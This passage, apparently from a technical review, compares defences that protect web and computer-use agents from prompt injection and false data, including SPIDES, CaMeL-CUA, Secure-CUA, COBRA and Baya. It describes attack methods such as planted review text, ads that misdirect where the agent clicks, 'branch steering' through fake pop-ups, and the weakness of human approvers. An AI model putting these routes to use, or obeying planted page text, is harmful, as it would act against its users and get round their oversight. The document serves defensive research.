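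Zverev and colleagues also built UCM+, a version of UCM that borrows the quarantined model from SPIDES. That model can return free text, but the agent never sees the answer and can only pass it on as a variable. UCM+ lost none of the cases because false data can't affect a decision if the agent doesn't see it. But the agent also can't base decisions on hidden data when the user wants it to.

SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, more than UCM on every model. It completed fewer than an undefended agent with both GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5, but more with the two Opus models. Its advantage with the Opus models comes at least partly from the model provider's safety filters, which blocked some replies when the agent's input included login details or phishing messages. SPIDES avoided some of these blocks by hiding such material from the main model.

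The comparison puts UCM at a slight disadvantage. Nikolić and colleagues let the agent fall back on free-text answers if the user approves them, which restored its full task success on GitLab. SPIDES could ask the user, but the MicroNet version of UCM never does, so it fails whenever a task requires a name or a passage from hidden content.

SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, roughly twice as much as an undefended agent. It queried the quarantined model an average of 1 to 3 times per task, compared with 8 to 34 times for UCM.

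### The cost in approvals

SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, largely because SOPGuard lets through more of the dangerous actions. For a fairer comparison, Zverev and colleagues measured the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals, a metric from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They required the other agents to get approval for any action that might break SPIDES's guarantees. With up to eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM on every model.

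The number of approvals varies widely between tasks. An agent that never reveals an untrusted value may need none, but once it reveals one, every later click on a trusted site needs approval. Buying the comfortable headphones could require separate approvals for adding them to the cart, opening the checkout and placing the order.

*Optimizing Agent Planning* reduces this burden by letting the user endorse a piece of untrusted data once. For example, a user who endorses an email containing a ten-item to-do list doesn't have to approve the ten actions separately. An agent that had this option, knew the security rules and could plan around them reduced the number of approvals on AgentDojo by up to 1.9 times. But the user has to read the email carefully, because an instruction they overlook there would become trusted.

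The figure of 1.84 may also be too low for tasks that depend on hidden data. All 15 such tasks in MicroNet used what Zverev and colleagues call a "negative fixture". If this means that the user's condition was never met, the right response would often have been to do nothing, which needs no approval. That would also explain how UCM+ agents completed most of these tasks without seeing the data they were supposed to base their decisions on.

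Outside the browser, a system can sometimes run an action first and then decide whether to keep its effects. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kinds of labels to an agent that runs commands on a computer. It lets a command finish but keeps its changes to files in a separate layer. If the changes break a policy, the user approves or discards them together. On office-style tasks, this cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 compared with the least restrictive sandbox tested, but the completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. A browser can't hold back an order once the shop has received it, so SPIDES has to decide before the click.

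### What the zero depends on

The result of zero assumes a perfect approver. In the tests, the simulated user approved every request during ordinary tasks and rejected every request that an attacker had influenced. For the false-data attacks, another language model judged whether an attacker had influenced a request.

Real people do much worse than the ideal user in the MicroNet tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Anthropic also ran sessions with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and the testers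 worked in a practice environment with little to lose.

People might pay more attention to requests from SPIDES, since it asks less often and could show where suspicious text came from. But at 1.84 requests per task, a user would still see 50 requests after about 27 tasks. The agents revealed hidden values between one and three times per task on average, so many attacks may have reached the main model and failed only because the simulated user refused the request. Zverev and colleagues don't report how many. UCM+ never asks the user, so its zero doesn't depend on the user's attention, although it completes fewer tasks.

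The labels must also be correct. In MicroNet they were correct by definition, because the people who built the sites labelled every element. On a real site, an operator could miss a field or fail to update the labels after a redesign. The user's list must be correct too. If the user has an account on a site but leaves it off the list, SPIDES treats the private data there as public and applies the weaker rule to clicks. If the user lists a malicious site, its operator can label an attack as trusted.

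Even correct labels can be too coarse, because the permitted readers are whole sites. SPIDES can't express that a private message is for only one person on a social network. In the recovery address case, only the rule about clicks prevented the leak.

Some services have begun to supply labels, though not for web pages. Microsoft worked with GitHub on the tools agents use to read GitHub repositories. These tools can now label content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private ones as trusted and private. This is much easier than labelling a shop page, because one label covers everything a tool returns.

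Zverev and colleagues designed both SPIDES and the benchmark, MicroNet. Claude Opus 4.8 generated the initial version of MicroNet, which they then revised dozens of times. They argue that they had to build their own benchmark because no existing one combined tasks across several sites with attacks both within and between sites. Their worst-case adversary is a stricter test than most, but its commands are fixed in advance. An attacker who knew the SPIDES policies could look for commands they allow.

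The six false-data attacks are also limited, because they all try to change a decision and none appears to test a false value that the agent copies into a form without seeing it. UCM+ would have had little protection against such an attack, because it never asks for approval and lets the agent pass hidden text along. The zeros for UCM+ and SPIDES are therefore weak evidence of how either handles false values of that kind.

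## Fixing the action and its target before untrusted text is read, in Secure-CUA

SPIDES decides whether an action may go ahead, but an agent can make an acceptable decision and still click the wrong thing. Secure-CUA (Choudhary et al., October 2026) treats the decision and the click as separate problems. In its example, a shop manager tells an agent to copy a customer's review, word for word, into a product's Description field. The page contains the review, an advertisement, and a form with Title and Description fields.

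A sentence in the review could persuade the agent to use the Title field instead, which would change the action it chooses. Or the agent could correctly choose the Description field, but a misleading advertisement could make it pick coordinates inside the Title field. The agent's reasoning would then look sensible, but the text would still go in the wrong place.

The wrong coordinates are a failure of action grounding, the step that turns an intention into a command on one element. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, argue that such failures are a security problem, not just an accuracy problem, because simple changes to the screen can turn a routine click into a privileged action, and the result looks like an ordinary mistake. Their defence checks both the image of the click target and the agent's stated reasoning, and blocks the click if either seems risky. It still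 relies on judging each action, whereas Secure-CUA tries to keep the attacker's content away from the model that locates the target.

### A whole program before the first screen

CaMeL-CUA, which Foerster and colleagues published in January 2026, applies Willison's split between planning and reading about as strictly as possible. The planner receives the user's request and writes a complete program before it has any information about the screen. Ordinary software then runs the program, which calls a quarantined vision model when it needs information about the screen. The vision model can describe what is there or return the coordinates of an element. The program compares the description with the planner's predictions and takes the matching branch.

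Text on a page can't add an action to this program, because the planner has finished before the page loads. The user can also inspect the program before it runs. However, the planner has to prepare for screens it never observes, and about half the steps in a typical plan are fallbacks that a given run doesn't use.

Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-CUA on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications and the Chrome browser. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model made for operating computers, it completed 15.0% of 339 tasks on a single attempt and 22.7% within three. Undefended UI-TARS appears to have done slightly better on a single attempt, completing about 17.7% of those tasks, even though CaMeL-CUA had a much larger model doing the planning. Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-CUA improved on undefended UI-TARS, from 24.4% to 29.0%, but the 29.0% allows three attempts, and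 both figures appear to include 30 additional tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default.

Larger models lost more of their ability to complete tasks under the defense. Of the 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete, CaMeL-CUA completed 28.4% on the first attempt and 56.9% within five attempts when it used Claude to look at the screen. Success depended mostly on the planner. Three very different vision models scored within 3.3 points of each other on one set of 60 tasks, while the choice of planner made a large difference on a smaller set.

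CaMeL-CUA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A variant that planned one step at a time, still without seeing the screen, reached similar success rates but used 29.6 times as many tokens because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

The program fixes a description of each target, such as the upvote button for a particular post, but the vision model locates the button by processing the whole screen, including anything an attacker has put there. Choudhary and colleagues misdirected this step in four of five runs on one WebArena task, so the agent pressed the wrong button even though the program ran exactly as the planner had written it.

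### Branches that a page can choose

An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. Suppose it includes a branch for dismissing a pop-up if one appears. If something on the page makes the vision model detect a pop-up, the program takes that branch and may click on content the attacker supplied. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It works even though the page gives the agent no instructions and the agent takes only actions that are in the plan.

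The Secure-CUA paper tests two checks on the vision model's reports: comparing them with the DOM, and having a second vision model confirm them. The paper's attacks got past both. Making the checks broad enough to catch more attacks also made them interfere with more ordinary tasks.

Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark for branch steering in October 2026. Across 74 attack configurations, 87.8% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL-CUA and 90.5% against an ordinary agent. These results show that a fixed program gives very little protection when one of its branches already leads to the harmful outcome. The researchers designed the tasks around this weakness, so the rates don't measure how often such attacks are possible on real pages.

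COBRA, the system proposed in Secure-CUA, attaches limits to each branch of the plan before the run begins. A branch that pays a bill might permit one operation on one site, with one payee. If the user's request leaves out a value that matters for security, such as a delivery address, COBRA is supposed to ask for it before committing to a plan. No attack on the benchmark succeeded against COBRA, and it kept 97% of its success on harmless tasks.

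However, a model generates the limits. When the researchers compared 30 sets of limits with their own, 28 were right, one blocked an authorised operation and one allowed an unauthorised one. The limits also can't verify that the condition for taking a branch was true, so if the user has authorised either of two outcomes, a false report can still lead the agent to choose the wrong one.

COBRA also gives a better idea of how much blind planning reduces task completion when the same model fills both roles. On 361 desktop tasks, with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both of COBRA's roles. Kimi K2.5's completion rate fell from 42.1% to 25.5%.

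### Programs over typed website interfaces

In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) keep the idea of a program written in advance but replace the clicks with function calls. A shop might offer a function that takes a search phrase and returns a list of products, each with a name, price and rating. The interface is typed, meaning each function declares the kinds of values it accepts and returns. Trusted code connects the function to its effect on the site, so no model has to find a button.

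To buy the best-rated headphones under £80, the program would search the shop, discard anything too expensive, sort the rest by rating and order the first. No language model would read anything on the site. If the task depended on what reviewers had written, the program could send each review to a quarantined model and store its answer, but the answer couldn't add a step to the program.

To estimate how many tasks suit this approach, six annotators sorted 860 WebArena tasks by whether someone could write the whole program beforehand. They judged that 81% needed no model while the program ran, 19% needed one to interpret text, and none needed a new plan partway through. These judgements assume that every site has a complete interface, but the built-in interface of WebArena's forum supports only 33% of the forum tasks.

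Chow and colleagues then built such an agent, Baya, which is the defence they compared with UCM on GitLab. Its hand-written interfaces cover four WebArena sites and use browser scripts for functions the sites didn't offer. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, averaged over three models, compared with 55.1% for an undefended browser agent. An ordinary agent that could use both the browser and the same functions completed 66.7%, so about half of the gain came from having the functions.

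Only 1.8% of Baya's programs called a language model as they ran, although the annotators had expected about 16% of tasks on those four sites to need one. An attacker therefore has very few models to influence. Another 16.7% of programs used a simple routine for matching similar text, which may sometimes have replaced interpretation. Some programs may have failed because they matched words where the task required understanding.

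Baya's security results are also more informative than the GitLab comparison with UCM, because the undefended agents in that comparison resisted every attack too. With other models and on WASP's forum tasks, attacks diverted undefended agents in up to 52.8% of cases, but none of the 84 attacks diverted Baya with any model.

Baya cost about $0.70 and took 327 seconds per task, about 4.4 times the cost and 5.5 times the time of the browser agent. These figures exclude the work of building and maintaining the interfaces. Piet and colleagues warn that if a model built the interfaces by exploring each site, a planted instruction could end up inside a function treated as trusted in every later task.

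A fixed program also adapts poorly to unexpected results. If the user mistypes "furniture", it may search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop, where an ordinary agent would notice and try again. Baya can rewrite a program up to three times after an error, using messages that contain no page content. However, an empty search result doesn't count as an error.

### Generation integrity and grounding integrity

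Secure-CUA uses the ordinary screen and plans one action at a time, so it doesn't need a typed interface or a plan for the whole task. Choudhary and colleagues divide everything the agent observes into a trusted part, o_T, and an untrusted part, o_U. On the product page, the form and its field labels are trusted, while the review and the advertisement are untrusted. The researchers then define two requirements.

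**Generation integrity** limits how the untrusted part can affect the agent's choice of action:

Generate(U, H, (o_T, o_U)) = f_act(o_T, f_end(o_U))

The left side is the action the agent chooses, given the user's instruction U, the history H, and the trusted and untrusted parts of the page. On the right, f_end extracts particular values from the untrusted part, and f_act computes the action from those values and the trusted part. The agent has to fix both functions from trusted information before it obtains any of the values. The equation must then hold whatever the attacker has written.

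In the example, f_end returns the text of the review, v, and f_act puts it into one fixed action:

f_act(o_T, v) = Type("Description field", v)

The review therefore determines what the agent types, but not where it types. Choudhary and colleagues call this bounded endorsement. Endorsing untrusted data means letting it influence a trusted result, and the bounds specify which data can do so and how. In Secure-CUA, the permission comes from a program written in advance, whereas in *Optimizing Agent Planning* it came from the user.

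**Grounding integrity** covers the step from the action to the screen:

Target[Ground(a, (o_T, o_U))] = Target[Ground(a, o_T)] = d, for every o_U

Ground turns the action a into clicks and keystrokes, Target is the element those commands actually affect, and d is the intended element. The commands must affect d whatever the untrusted part contains. If an advertisement causes the agent to type the review into the Title field, the agent violates this requirement even though it chose the correct action.

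CaMeL-CUA's fixed program addresses the first requirement, but its vision model can violate the second, as happened when the wrong button was pressed. Typed website functions avoid this problem because trusted code determines what each call affects.

### Copying the review into the right field

Secure-CUA divides the work among three models, and ordinary software controls what each receives. At the start of a step, a browser extension covers every untrusted region with a numbered placeholder. Each placeholder gives basic facts, such as the element's type, its approximate length and whether it is clickable. The software also removes the same content from the accessibility tree.

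The first model, called the actuator, receives the user's instruction, the history and the masked page. It writes a small program, or action transaction, that will produce exactly one action. If the review is behind placeholder 7, the program could be:

```
review = query(7, "Return the full text of this review", str)
emit(Type("Description field", review))
```

The software validates the program before running it. The program may use conditions, arithmetic and short loops, but it can't import other code or define functions. Target descriptions must be fixed text, so the program can't build one from something it has read. An action may include retrieved values only in the text that the agent types or in the final answer to the user.

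The software then runs the program and sends its question to an isolated query model. This model sees region 7 and any masked region that encloses it, with the rest blacked out. It doesn't receive the user's task or the history. It can return a Boolean, a number, a choice from a fixed list or free text. The software keeps free text hidden and gives the program only a reference to it. The program can compare the hidden text with a fixed phrase, store it for a later step or pass it to a typing action, but it can't alter the text.

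Next, a grounding model has to find the Description field. It receives the operation, the description of the target and the masked screen, and returns a pair of coordinates. It never receives the review, and a placeholder covers the misleading advertisement.

The software looks up the element at those coordinates and checks that the action suits it, such as typing into an editable field. If the target is in a masked region, the program must have named that region and normally must have queried it in the same step. The software also confirms that the page hasn't changed since the actuator saw it.

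The software clicks the field and inserts the review only after that. A sentence in the review about the Title field becomes part of the product description. The software masks the field from then on, so the actuator won't read the review when it looks at the form in the next step.

If any check fails before the browser has acted, the software cancels the step and sends the actuator a standard message that contains no page content. The actuator then writes a new program for a fresh view of the page. This lets Secure-CUA deal with cookie notices and login pages when they appear, which is its main practical advantage over CaMeL-CUA, where they have to be anticipated.

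The same method works for decisions. If the user wants the headphones only when most reviewers find them comfortable, the program can ask for a Boolean about each review, count the answers and click Buy if more than half are true.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a similar design, SA-CUA, that also covers desktop applications. Its planner sees the screen with all but the trusted content masked, and receives answers about the masked content as hidden variables. The user keeps a list of trusted websites and email contacts, and the system treats any file downloaded from the internet as untrusted.

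### The theorem and its assumptions

Choudhary and colleagues prove that every finite run satisfies both requirements at every step, even against an attacker who adapts to what the agent does. The theorem requires that, in every state the agent can reach, choosing actions satisfies generation integrity and turning them into commands satisfies grounding integrity. It also requires trusted software to control every interaction with the application.

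The proof is by induction. A run with no steps violates nothing. If a run has been safe so far, the next step is safe too, because the conditions cover anything the attacker might have written by then. The proof is sound but unsurprising, since the conditions already require each step to be safe. It is harder to establish whether Secure-CUA meets them.

The argument that it does relies on several assumptions:

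- Every piece of content that an attacker controls has an untrusted label.
- The user's instruction, the application's own interface, the browser and the software that runs the agent are all sound.
- The grounding model locates targets accurately.

The theorem depends heavily on the last assumption. Masking stops an attacker's content from causing a grounding error, but the model can still make one by itself. If the model confused the two fields, the software would accept the Title field, because it is editable too. Liu and colleagues count ordinary errors of this kind as part of the security problem, but the theorem excludes them by assumption.

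The actuator also sees the length of the text behind each placeholder, rounded to the nearest five characters. An attacker can therefore affect what the actuator sees by changing the length of a review, but the length is too little information to carry an instruction.

The theorem also doesn't cover the quality of the program. The actuator could write a program that misinterprets the user's request or lets a review determine something it shouldn't, and the software would still enforce it.

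### Whether masking is enough

Choudhary and colleagues argue that masking or filtering a page doesn't by itself control how untrusted content influences actions. They object to Prismata's read-only text, and they also point out that UCM returns the quarantined model's answers to the main model without restricting how it uses them. In the formula, UCM restricts f_end but not f_act.

This is compatible with Nikolić and colleagues' claim that UCM secures control flow. When a UCM agent learns that a reviewer finds the headphones comfortable, no rule limits what it does with that fact, but the attacker can't tell it what to do. Secure-CUA requires the agent to write down how it will use the answer before it reads the untrusted text. Software can then check that the agent follows this rule, and a badly behaved model can't invent a new use for the answer afterwards.

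The separation is incomplete because the actuator's history includes the action each program produced, though not the retrieved text. If a program clicks Buy only when the answer is yes, the actuator can infer the answer at the next step. Untrusted content therefore still influences later programs, but only through a choice among actions that an earlier program allowed.

The answer can still be wrong even when the rule is written first. Choudhary and colleagues say that a wrong answer can satisfy generation integrity, as long as it affects the action only in the way the program specified. Selection hijacking, which lets a marketplace seller pass off the wrong product to a UCM agent, might therefore work against Secure-CUA too. SPIDES would ask the user before the click, but Secure-CUA's published design doesn't include this step.

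Secure-CUA has a clearer advantage when a task needs free text. In the example, the agent can copy a review without any of the models that choose or locate the action having read it. With UCM, the user would have to approve the text first. Secure-CUA's agents requested free text in 47.6% of their queries. Choudhary and colleagues take this as a sign of how much UCM's restricted answers would exclude, but the figure is probably an overestimate, because a program can request a username as free text just to compare it with a known name. A UCM agent could ask whether the name matches and get a Boolean.

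### Results on 400 ordinary tasks

Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA on 400 WebArena tasks, 100 each from a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and GitLab. They ran each task five times with each of Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, making 6,000 runs of Secure-CUA. They also ran an undefended agent and CaMeL-CUA on the same tasks.

| Agent | Task success | Tokens per task | Time per task |
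|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 55.12% | about 375,000 | about 141 seconds |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 414,000 | 426 seconds |
| CaMeL-CUA | 13.17% | 182,000 | 408 seconds |

Secure-CUA completed nearly as many tasks as the undefended agent, but it used 10.3% more tokens and took about three times as long. Part of the delay comes from querying several models one after another. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that running independent queries at the same time would reduce it.

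The average loss was only 1.57 points, but results differed widely between models. With Gemini, Secure-CUA did better than the undefended agent on all four sites, by as much as 20.4 points on the shop's administration pages. Choudhary and colleagues think that dividing the work may have helped by giving the actuator less to read. Since the overall average still fell, the other two models must have lost more than 5.5 points on average. The worst result was a drop of 13.4 points with Claude Opus 5. Someone choosing a model for Secure-CUA should expect either a gain or a loss of more than one or two points.

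None of these runs contained an attack, so 53.55% measures the defence's effect on task performance, not how well it protects the agent. The case for its security rests on the design and the theorem. Choudhary and colleagues don't report testing Secure-CUA against the attack they used on CaMeL-CUA's target location, though the masks should stop it. Testing with attacks could reveal regions the labels missed or software mistakes that a proof about an ideal system can't reveal. Secure-CUA might also compare better in such a test, since the undefended agent would probably fail more tasks, as it did in Villa and colleagues' pop-up tests.

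Choudhary and colleagues also wrote the labels by hand. Their rules contain 18 entries for the forum, 24 for the shop, 66 for GitLab and 123 for the administration pages, so the measured success rate applies to sites that someone has first studied carefully. The undefended agent and CaMeL-CUA need no labels, and the comparison doesn't count this extra work for Secure-CUA. Choudhary and colleagues suggest inferring labels automatically, as UCM and Prismata do, but mistakes in those labels could lead to more queries or a weaker guarantee.

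The comparison with CaMeL-CUA is the least reliable. CaMeL-CUA used GPT-5 as its planner in every run, while the three newer models wrote Secure-CUA's programs. Foerster and colleagues found that the planner largely determines CaMeL-CUA's success, so the older model may explain much of the 40-point gap. CaMeL-CUA also got only one plan per run, whereas much of its success on OSWorld came from repeated attempts. COBRA's results with Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that a newer planner can keep about three quarters of an ordinary agent's success, although those results came from five attempts and different tasks.

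Baya also writes a whole program in advance, and it completed 77.8% of tasks on the same four sites, so writing the program in advance is unlikely to be the main problem. Unlike CaMeL-CUA, Baya doesn't have to predict what each screen will look like. CaMeL-CUA's low score may therefore be due more to planning clicks without seeing the page than to planning ahead. Separating this from the effect of the older planner would require running CaMeL-CUA with the same three models that Secure-CUA used.

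Secure-CUA and CaMeL-CUA both used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to locate targets, while the undefended agent used its newer main model. Some of Secure-CUA's losses may therefore come from the older grounding model rather than from masking.

The evaluation doesn't include UCM, the closest alternative, so there is no direct evidence that writing a program for each action preserves more tasks than giving the agent restricted answers.
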